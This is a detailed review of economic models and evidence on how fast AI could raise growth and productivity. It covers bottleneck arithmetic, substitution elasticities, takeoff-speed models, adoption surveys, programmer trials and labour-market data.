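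A scholar of technology studies made a related case in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026. The scholar argues that early users show others what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The scholar finds the adoption of generative AI so far completely normal, even boring. The argument draws on decades of sociology about how people learn to use tools, but it describes this process without measuring its speed. It also mainly concerns people who choose a tool for themselves, whereas the managers' decision matters most when managers impose one.

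The AI Futures Project's second argument is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might redesign a factory. This argument is harder to answer with historical evidence. The group acknowledges that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms need robots or must refit their factories. It expects AI to help with planning and paperwork, and superintelligent systems to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

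That help would remove some of the obstacles that delayed electrification but not others. Firms spent years learning by trial and error how to lay out an electric factory, and a capable AI system might make that work much shorter. Training might also take less time if AI did more of the work itself. But owners kept their steam-powered plants because they had already paid for them, and better advice would not have made those plants worthless. A new competitor could have started without them, though it would still have needed money, a building and cheap electricity. Regulating utilities was a political problem, and politicians can reject a good plan.

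The historical record is also small and selective. David and Wright worried that economists were calling so many inventions general-purpose technologies that history might be too short to contain that many revolutions. People usually give a technology that name after it has spread through much of the economy, so the cases are disproportionately technologies with long histories of adoption. With steam, electricity and earlier computing, people also had to do most of the thinking about how to reorganise work. These cases are good evidence that people often need decades to reorganise work, but very little evidence about how long it would take if the technology could do much of that thinking.

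The comparison with earlier factories is weakest for AI companies. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion and the speed of capability gains as separate disagreements, and the history of electrification is mainly evidence about diffusion. As the AI Futures Project points out, AI companies face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI. They can start using a new model for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. They still have to obtain chips and wait for experiments to finish, but those delays have little in common with the ones that kept steam engines in use until the 1920s.

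## Economic models of bottlenecks

Economists have tried to calculate how much bottlenecks would hold back an economy in which AI did most of the thinking. Their results range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to output that approaches infinity before 2060. A few assumptions explain most of the difference.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose AI can speed up a share p of the time a project takes, and makes that part s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by this factor:

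speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel.

If trials take up 80 per cent of a drug programme's time and AI can speed up only the rest, then p = 0.2. With s = 100, the programme needs 0.8 + 0.002 = 0.802 of its former time, so it runs about 1.25 times as fast. If AI can speed up 80 per cent of a software research project, then with the same s the project needs 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its former time and runs about 4.8 times as fast. Faster AI would hardly help in either case, because even if s were infinite, the drug programme would run only 1.25 times as fast and the software project 5 times as fast.

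Those values of p are illustrative, but they show how hard it would be to make a century of progress in a decade. That requires a tenfold speed-up, which a single project with s = 100 could reach only if AI accelerated about 91 per cent of the work.

The formula treats the slow part as fixed, although better AI might remove some slow steps. It also measures how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. If AI proposed a hundred times as many promising drugs, and hospitals could find enough patients to test them on, many more drugs would become available each year, even if each took as long as before.

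### Growth when some tasks are essential

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. It divides production into tasks that either people or machines perform. Producers can often use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce, and the paper's central question is how much this helps. Its results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. When σ is low, having more of one input does little to make up for having less of another.

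Suppose AI multiplies the output of some tasks by s, those tasks account for a share p of all costs, and the output of every other task stays the same. In the standard model, total output rises by this factor:

gain = ((1 − p) + p × s^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is one-half, this is the speed-up formula. The table shows the gain for an economy where the improved tasks make up half of costs.

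| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if half the tasks improve 100-fold | Gain if they improve without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30.25 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve least cap output. When it is one or higher, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues think values below one are more realistic, partly because at higher values, accumulating machines would make growth explode even without any automation of research.

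They connect this to an observation the economist William Baumol made in the 1960s. Farming became so productive that food became cheap, and farming now accounts for a small share of American output. People spend more of their income on services that improve slowly. As an economy gets better at something, further improvements in it add less to overall growth. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year until they do nearly everything. Growth only settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

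Growth can explode in these models if AI also takes over research. If machines did every research task, and each discovery made the next one easier, output would become infinite within a finite time. Infinite output is impossible, so growth would instead accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. When σ is one, this can happen even if machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, but when σ is below one, they must do all of them.

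Even full automation might not be enough to accelerate economic growth. Useful ideas may become harder to find, and Aghion and colleagues compare AI to a better fisherman who cannot put more fish in the pond. Physical laws also limit some essential processes, such as turning heat into electricity. After the Second World War, the fastest computers became about 100 billion times faster while power stations improved only modestly, and economic growth did not accelerate.

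The history of computing is good evidence that extreme progress on a few tasks has limited value, but like the history of electrification, it is weaker evidence about a technology that could do most of the thinking.

### How much weak links slow growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this argument. It calls the slow, essential tasks "weak links" and sets σ at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise total output by 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18 per cent.

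The second figure is very sensitive to σ. When σ is 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and when it is 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any work the former office workers would do next. If many of them became nurses or builders, the gain would be larger.

Over longer periods, machines can take on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Their data are rough. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement".

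They then simulated two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation across private business. Annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

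Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines would eventually be able to do every task. In the simulation based on private business, this makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years but an enormous difference afterwards, so growth statistics would be little help in predicting which future was coming. Even in the middle case, where people always keep some tasks but a shrinking share of them, the weak links would delay the acceleration for generations, but growth would eventually approach 19 per cent a year.

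Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's work as a strong reason to expect modest effects over that period. Others accept much of the framework but reject the dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The timing of automation matters just as much, since it determines how long the weak links last.

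### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem, which applies to small changes. Under the theorem, the gain in an economy's productivity equals the share of the economy that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there.

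Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and assumed that firms could profitably use it for just under a quarter of those within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would save about 27 per cent of labour costs on these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so that total would fall by about 14.4 per cent.

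0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

The estimated gain in total factor productivity is 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on studies of early chatbots and did not include any acceleration of science. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the working paper of April 2024 put the gain at no more than 0.71 per cent, or about 0.55 per cent after adjusting for tasks that are harder to learn. The paper's published version (2025) lowered the upper limit to 0.66 per cent. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt AI in production.

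Other economists have used different numbers in similar calculations. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used new experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and assumed that models would keep improving at the same rate. It put the average productivity boost over the decade at 175 per cent, where Acemoglu had used a 27 per cent saving, and estimated a total gain of about 20 per cent.

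That last substitution inflates the answer, because a cost saving cannot exceed 100 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much reduces the labour cost per unit by about 64 per cent. With a 64 per cent saving, the same calculation gives a gain of roughly 7 per cent over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and still about ten times Acemoglu's.

This method can give 0.66, 7 or 20 per cent, so its results mostly reflect the inputs people choose. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely measured the most important inputs directly, especially how quickly the gains shrink as AI moves to harder tasks and other firms. Hulten's theorem is also unsuited to a fast takeoff, because it describes small changes to an economy that otherwise stays the same.

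### Models in which growth explodes

Tom Davidson built an influential model of a fast takeoff in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson starts by guessing how much computing power it would take, using today's methods, to train an AI system that could do every cognitive task, and how much less would be enough for one that could do 20 per cent of those tasks, weighted by economic value. The model then simulates how quickly developers would get from the less capable system to the more capable one by spending more, buying better chips and finding better algorithms. As AI improves, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the rest of the transition.

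Davidson's median estimate for this period was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one. His model includes bottlenecks, since it too sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. The takeoff is still fast because AI learns the remaining tasks quickly, so no bottleneck lasts long. Later work by Davidson and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts that work with Jones and Tonetti's, and explains that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

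The research group Epoch AI added investment decisions to this kind of model in *GATE* (2025). Investors pay for computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. This raises output and leaves more to invest. Growth in the model is "semi-endogenous", meaning that research improves technology, but research effort must keep growing to sustain the pace. GATE also includes adjustment costs, the losses from expanding too quickly. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and see how the results change.

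Both models depend heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate each further task, which nobody knows. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the main assumptions of such models as rigorously as others test climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with events. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They expect obstacles to eventually turn accelerating growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when this would happen for AI research.

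### The technology explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress a "technology explosion". Their forecast of a century's progress in a decade rests on a simple equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some work is duplicated. The exponent −2.4 means that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Both values come from studies of past economic growth.

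For progress to become ten times faster immediately, S has to rise about 21.5-fold. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year to offset increasing difficulty, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year for a decade, or around ten-million-fold in total. According to the equation, that would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

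So far the equation includes only cognitive work. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add laboratories, equipment and physical labour, and give cognitive work 70 per cent of the weight because labour accounts for about that share of research spending. They combine the two with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which matters more than any other number in their calculation.

Suppose cognitive effort has a 70 per cent weight in research and rises ten-million-fold, while the number of laboratories and technicians stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive effort and these other inputs is one, the combined research effort rises about 79,000-fold (10,000,000^0.7). If the elasticity is one-half, the combined effort cannot rise more than about 3.3-fold (1/0.3), and technology would advance only about two and a half times as fast as before, even at first. Growth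 economists usually choose a value below one for the whole economy, but there is little direct evidence about the right value for research by AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the slowest field does not determine the average rate of progress. If medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might still advance enough to amount to a century's worth of progress overall. Recent results show this unevenness. Genewein and colleagues list achievements by AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster methods of multiplying matrices and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Everything on their list belongs to mathematics or computing, except for work on new uses for existing drugs.

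Averaging progress across fields misrepresents the economy if the fields depend on one another. A century of progress in mathematics would not amount to a century of progress overall if its applications needed materials that nobody had tested. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this in a footnote, noting that a sector may shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. Their argument is stronger for dangers that arise within one fast field, such as software that finds security flaws.

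### Experiments that take time

Some experiments cannot run faster however clever the experimenter is. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated a researcher looking for useful discoveries among many dead ends, where some discoveries become possible only after others. Greater intelligence made the researcher better at choosing what to test, but a digital test always took one unit of time and a physical test always took 100.

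A researcher who always chose the best available test needed 9.4 units to finish in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Even in the physical setting, a very intelligent researcher finished nearly nine times as fast as an ordinary one by wasting fewer tests. The limit comes partly from the simulation's design, because Luuk fixed the length of a test and had the researcher choose tests one at a time. Real laboratories can run many experiments at once and sometimes find faster ways to measure the same thing.

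MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make full use of such options. If experiments were the main obstacle, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI systems could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people to run more experiments until robots could take over. Simulation works well only where scientists already understand the underlying processes, so it would help least with new drugs and unfamiliar materials.

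In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a harder test of their argument, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that researchers do the easily divided work first, so each additional researcher helps less, until everyone is waiting for experiments that must happen in sequence. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort would initially speed up progress about 178,000-fold under the original equation, but about thirteenfold under Trammell's version. Thirteenfold is still above the tenfold target, but the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is then no longer clear.

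### Robots, factories and energy

New designs change the physical world only when someone builds them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would also cause an "industrial explosion", in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Today, building more machines eventually stops raising output because there are too few people to run them. If robots could do almost all skilled physical work, this limit would disappear and industry could keep doubling.

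Their estimate of the speed begins with construction times. Leaving aside permits, a power station or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Suppose a group of automated factories could build a copy of itself in two years at full capacity, and spent three-quarters of its capacity doing so. The number of factories would grow 1.75-fold every two years, or roughly 32 per cent a year, and double about every two and a half years. The whole economy would grow more slowly at first, because these factories would be only a small part of it.

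The paper also estimates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid robot cost about $100,000 in early 2025. If it worked almost around the clock, it might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other running costs, it would earn back its price in under six months.

This calculation assumes a robot that does not yet exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. The calculation also uses today's wages, which would fall in many manual jobs if robots became plentiful. But robots would probably get cheaper. If their price fell by a fifth with every doubling of total production, as the price of solar panels has, it would be about 97.5 per cent lower by the time factories were making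 a billion a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start because people would have to build the early generations of robots.

Energy would limit growth only at levels far above current use. Human energy production equals about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans would supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. Solar panels convert about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so the area needed would be about five times larger. The panels would also need around 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining of low-grade rock, more economical designs or substitute materials to cover the shortage.

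These figures suggest that industry could eventually become far larger, but they are little help in estimating how quickly. Every doubling would need more mines, power lines, chip factories and transport, and the slowest of these to expand would hold back the others. Local opposition and planning laws could add years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that governments would face strong economic and military pressure to remove legal obstacles, and that one country willing to do so could soon have most of the world's industry. They may be right about permits, but mines would still take time to dig.

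### Weak links and danger

These models all measure output, technology or automation, not danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward. AI has to strengthen nearly every link in the chain to raise growth substantially, but an attacker has to break only one. Jones's example is someone using a system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If essential tasks are hard to replace, as the economists who forecast slow growth assume, an attack on one could do great damage while the growth figures still looked ordinary.

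## How far AI has spread and what it has done to productivity

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised the hours, because a tool that people rarely use is unlikely to have changed how they work. The AI Futures Project replied that time is a poor measure of importance, giving the example of Amazon, where the average person spends only a few minutes a week. It also predicted that the hours would rise quickly.

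On those figures, AI raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which amounts to assuming that people get 25 per cent more done while using AI. Even a real gain of that size would be hard to find in national statistics.

The two sides were looking at different measures of AI's spread and effects. Reach is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and intensity is the share of working time they spend using it. Depth is how far firms have reorganised work around AI. The aggregate effect is the change in output, pay or employment across an economy. Reach has grown quickly since 2024, but there is less evidence on the other three.

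### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI's reach differ mainly because they come from surveys of different people. The 2024 figures come from a survey of individuals, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) tracks its results. The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* follows the national rate from that survey, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts it by firm size. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

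| Who answered | What counted as use | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Generative AI outside work | 36% (August 2024) | 50% (November 2025) |
| US workers | Generative AI at work | 33% (August 2024) | 41% (November 2025) |
| US businesses | AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) |
| US businesses with at least 250 staff | AI in any business function | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |
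| Executives in four countries | Their firm actively uses AI | | 69% (early 2026) |

The Census rate is low partly because it gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50 to 60 per cent.

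The rise from about 12 to 30 per cent in the share of large firms reporting AI use does not show that adoption more than doubled, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. Before then, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", rather than in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that the national rate under the old wording grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the Bureau to ask firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", which may change their answers.

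Under the broader wording, the national rate rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by early 2030, a little over seven years after the release of ChatGPT. Electricity took 36 years from its first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. This comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it was, because a firm counts as a user if someone there asked a chatbot one question in a two-week period, whereas a factory had to buy motors and run them. Still, AI has not been slow to reach businesses by historical standards.

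In May 2026 about 40 per cent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 34 per cent in finance and 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care was slightly above the national average by October, at 27.6 per cent, although Narayanan and Kapoor take several of their examples of caution from that sector. Some of this use is probably administrative, since the survey question covers billing as well as treatment.

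### How much they use it

More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but they averaged an hour and a half a week. That is just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, close to the top of the range for all American workers in 2024. Executives are not typical workers, and a programmer who supervises AI agents all day would report far more use.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an even starker example of low-intensity use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose a suitable model automatically. Millions of people who had not learned which model to pick no longer needed to. Developers can sometimes remove an obstacle to diffusion much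 faster than users can change their habits.

Outside work, AI's effects remained slight for many people. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that during a few weeks off for his wedding, he used AI only for searches and creative work, such as a seating chart. He thinks food, transport and family life have barely changed. He also thinks AI is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy. Lambert expects diffusion to take around 50 years, with the first five nearly over. Someone could accept his account of ordinary life and still worry about what a few laboratories might do in those 50 years.

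### Professionals who don't wait for permission

Official surveys of firms can miss people who use AI without telling their employers, and the AI Futures Project emphasizes this informal use. One of the group's writers, a doctor in the San Francisco area, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything.

The group also cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The public learns that lawyers use AI mainly when they cite cases that an AI system invented. In a survey of programmers, 62 per cent already used AI to help write code, and another 14 per cent planned to start soon.

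Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures are of little use in judging risk unless one knows what people use AI for. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its figure included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, because an unreliable chatbot can still catch mistakes and doctors remain liable for malpractice if they follow bad advice.

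That 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's figure that 76 per cent of doctors use ChatGPT for clinical decisions. "Clinical decisions" could cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment, and neither figure measures how many decisions AI changed.

Better evidence on informal use comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including law, teaching, accounting and software development. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work, but only about 7 per cent did so every day.

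Both sides are therefore partly right. Many professionals did start using AI without waiting for permission, but most of those who did used it only occasionally. Occasional use is unlikely to have much effect on the economy as a whole, but it could matter more for safety, because the rules that make hospitals slow to buy software don't apply to a doctor's private account.

### Whether firms have reorganised work

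Employers made a large difference to chatbot use in Denmark. Where they encouraged chatbots, supplied a company version and trained their staff, 93 per cent of workers had used one, 28 per cent used one daily, and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Firms that offer training may also have keener staff, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

In workplaces with an active policy, about 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Most users (85 per cent) spent at least some of the time they saved on other parts of their jobs.

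American firms had made only shallow changes by the start of 2026. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to assist people with their tasks, and 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. This looks much more like the early electrification of factories, when owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, than the later redesign of factories around a separate motor for each machine.

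Firms that used AI more widely also performed better commercially and were more likely to have cut jobs. One would expect this if the gains come from reorganisation, but successful firms can also afford more experiments. A survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations.

### Trials with programmers

Surveys of time saved rely on people's sense of their own speed, which the best-known trial of AI at work suggests can be badly wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

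The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning researchers had expected the work to take nearly 40 per cent less time.

The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, so an expert's knowledge of them mattered a lot. Other experiments had found large gains on simpler work. In one, programmers built a basic web server 56 per cent faster with AI, but that task is unlike most programming and resembles much of the models' training data. Becker and colleagues warned that their own result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

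METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first study now took about 18 per cent less time with AI (margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Newly recruited programmers took about 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both margins of error include no effect.

METR does not trust these results, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thinks the real speed-up was larger than it measured.

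The refusals are good evidence that programmers had come to depend on AI, but weaker evidence that it made them more productive, because participants in the first trial also thought the tools were helping when the tools were slowing them down.

METR has since tried other methods, with very different results:

- METR (2026) analysed records of how seven of its own technical staff used a coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that on the tasks they gave the agent, they saved enough time to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The author called this a soft upper bound, because people also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped.
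- METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, as Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling* reports. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.
- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

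The last of these was a pilot in which everyone used AI, so it cannot show how much either model improved on a person working without it. But the 1.8-fold difference between the two models suggests that estimates of AI's usefulness go out of date quickly. The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. People may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, which is a reason to discount every self-reported figure, including the hours that Danish workers said they saved.

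### From faster coding to finished software

A large speed-up on one task may do little for final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that compared programmers who used AI tools with others who didn't. Coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by 50 per cent and the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

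The researchers blame the human work that comes after the code is written. Their figures fit the speed-up formula for bottlenecks fairly well. If coding is a little over a third of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases will rise by 30 per cent, provided everything else takes as long as before. The flat downloads suggest a further limit that no improvement in coding would remove, because users have only so much attention for new apps.

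The researchers also expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks, such as by taking over more of the later work, but tests suggest that current models still need to improve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some firms may therefore have held back from deeper changes because the technology was not yet good enough, as with self-driving cars.

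### Pay, hiring and the missing jobs

The most careful study of pay and employment is the Danish one, in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. They compared changes in pay and hours for workers who adopted chatbots with those for similar workers who did not.

They found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily and reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at much the same rate as others. The one clear change was that adopters were more likely to move into new occupations, often in IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings,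 but too few people moved to affect the average.

The study measures pay and employment, so it does not directly show changes in productivity. If workers got more done but their employers kept the gains, wages might not move. The study would also miss any effect that fell equally on adopters and non-adopters, such as managers everywhere becoming reluctant to hire because they expected AI to improve. Its records end before AI agents could do hours of work on their own.

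Executives' answers from early 2026 are more recent but less precise. Nine in ten told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

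Newer American figures look more worrying. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, and the Burning Glass Institute. The report finds that the United States now has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

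They also caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and many companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The decline began five months after ChatGPT appeared, and even at the end of 2023 only 3 to 5 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI is therefore unlikely to have caused the first year of the decline, though it could have caused more of it later.

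The report's figures on job advertisements are more closely connected with AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. But some of those industries may also have hired most heavily during the pandemic.

A partial check comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. A researcher who looked only at exposed occupations could easily have blamed AI. Repeating the comparison with records from 2025 and 2026 would show whether adopting firms still do not account for the fall.

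### Why weak effects fit more than one explanation

Suppose everyone at a firm uses AI for two hours of a 40-hour week and gets two and a half hours' worth of work done in that time. They also spend half an hour a week learning the tools and changing their routines, which cancels out the gain, so the firm's measured productivity stays the same. Measured productivity also stays the same at a second firm, where people use AI for two hours a week but save no time.

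The first firm is at the bottom of a J-curve, while the second may never see a gain. Figures on output and hours would not distinguish the two. Humlum and Vestergaard favour the first interpretation for Denmark, where they found plenty of training and reorganisation but no change in pay or hours. Their evidence fits the early part of a J-curve well, but the upturn had not appeared by the end of 2024.

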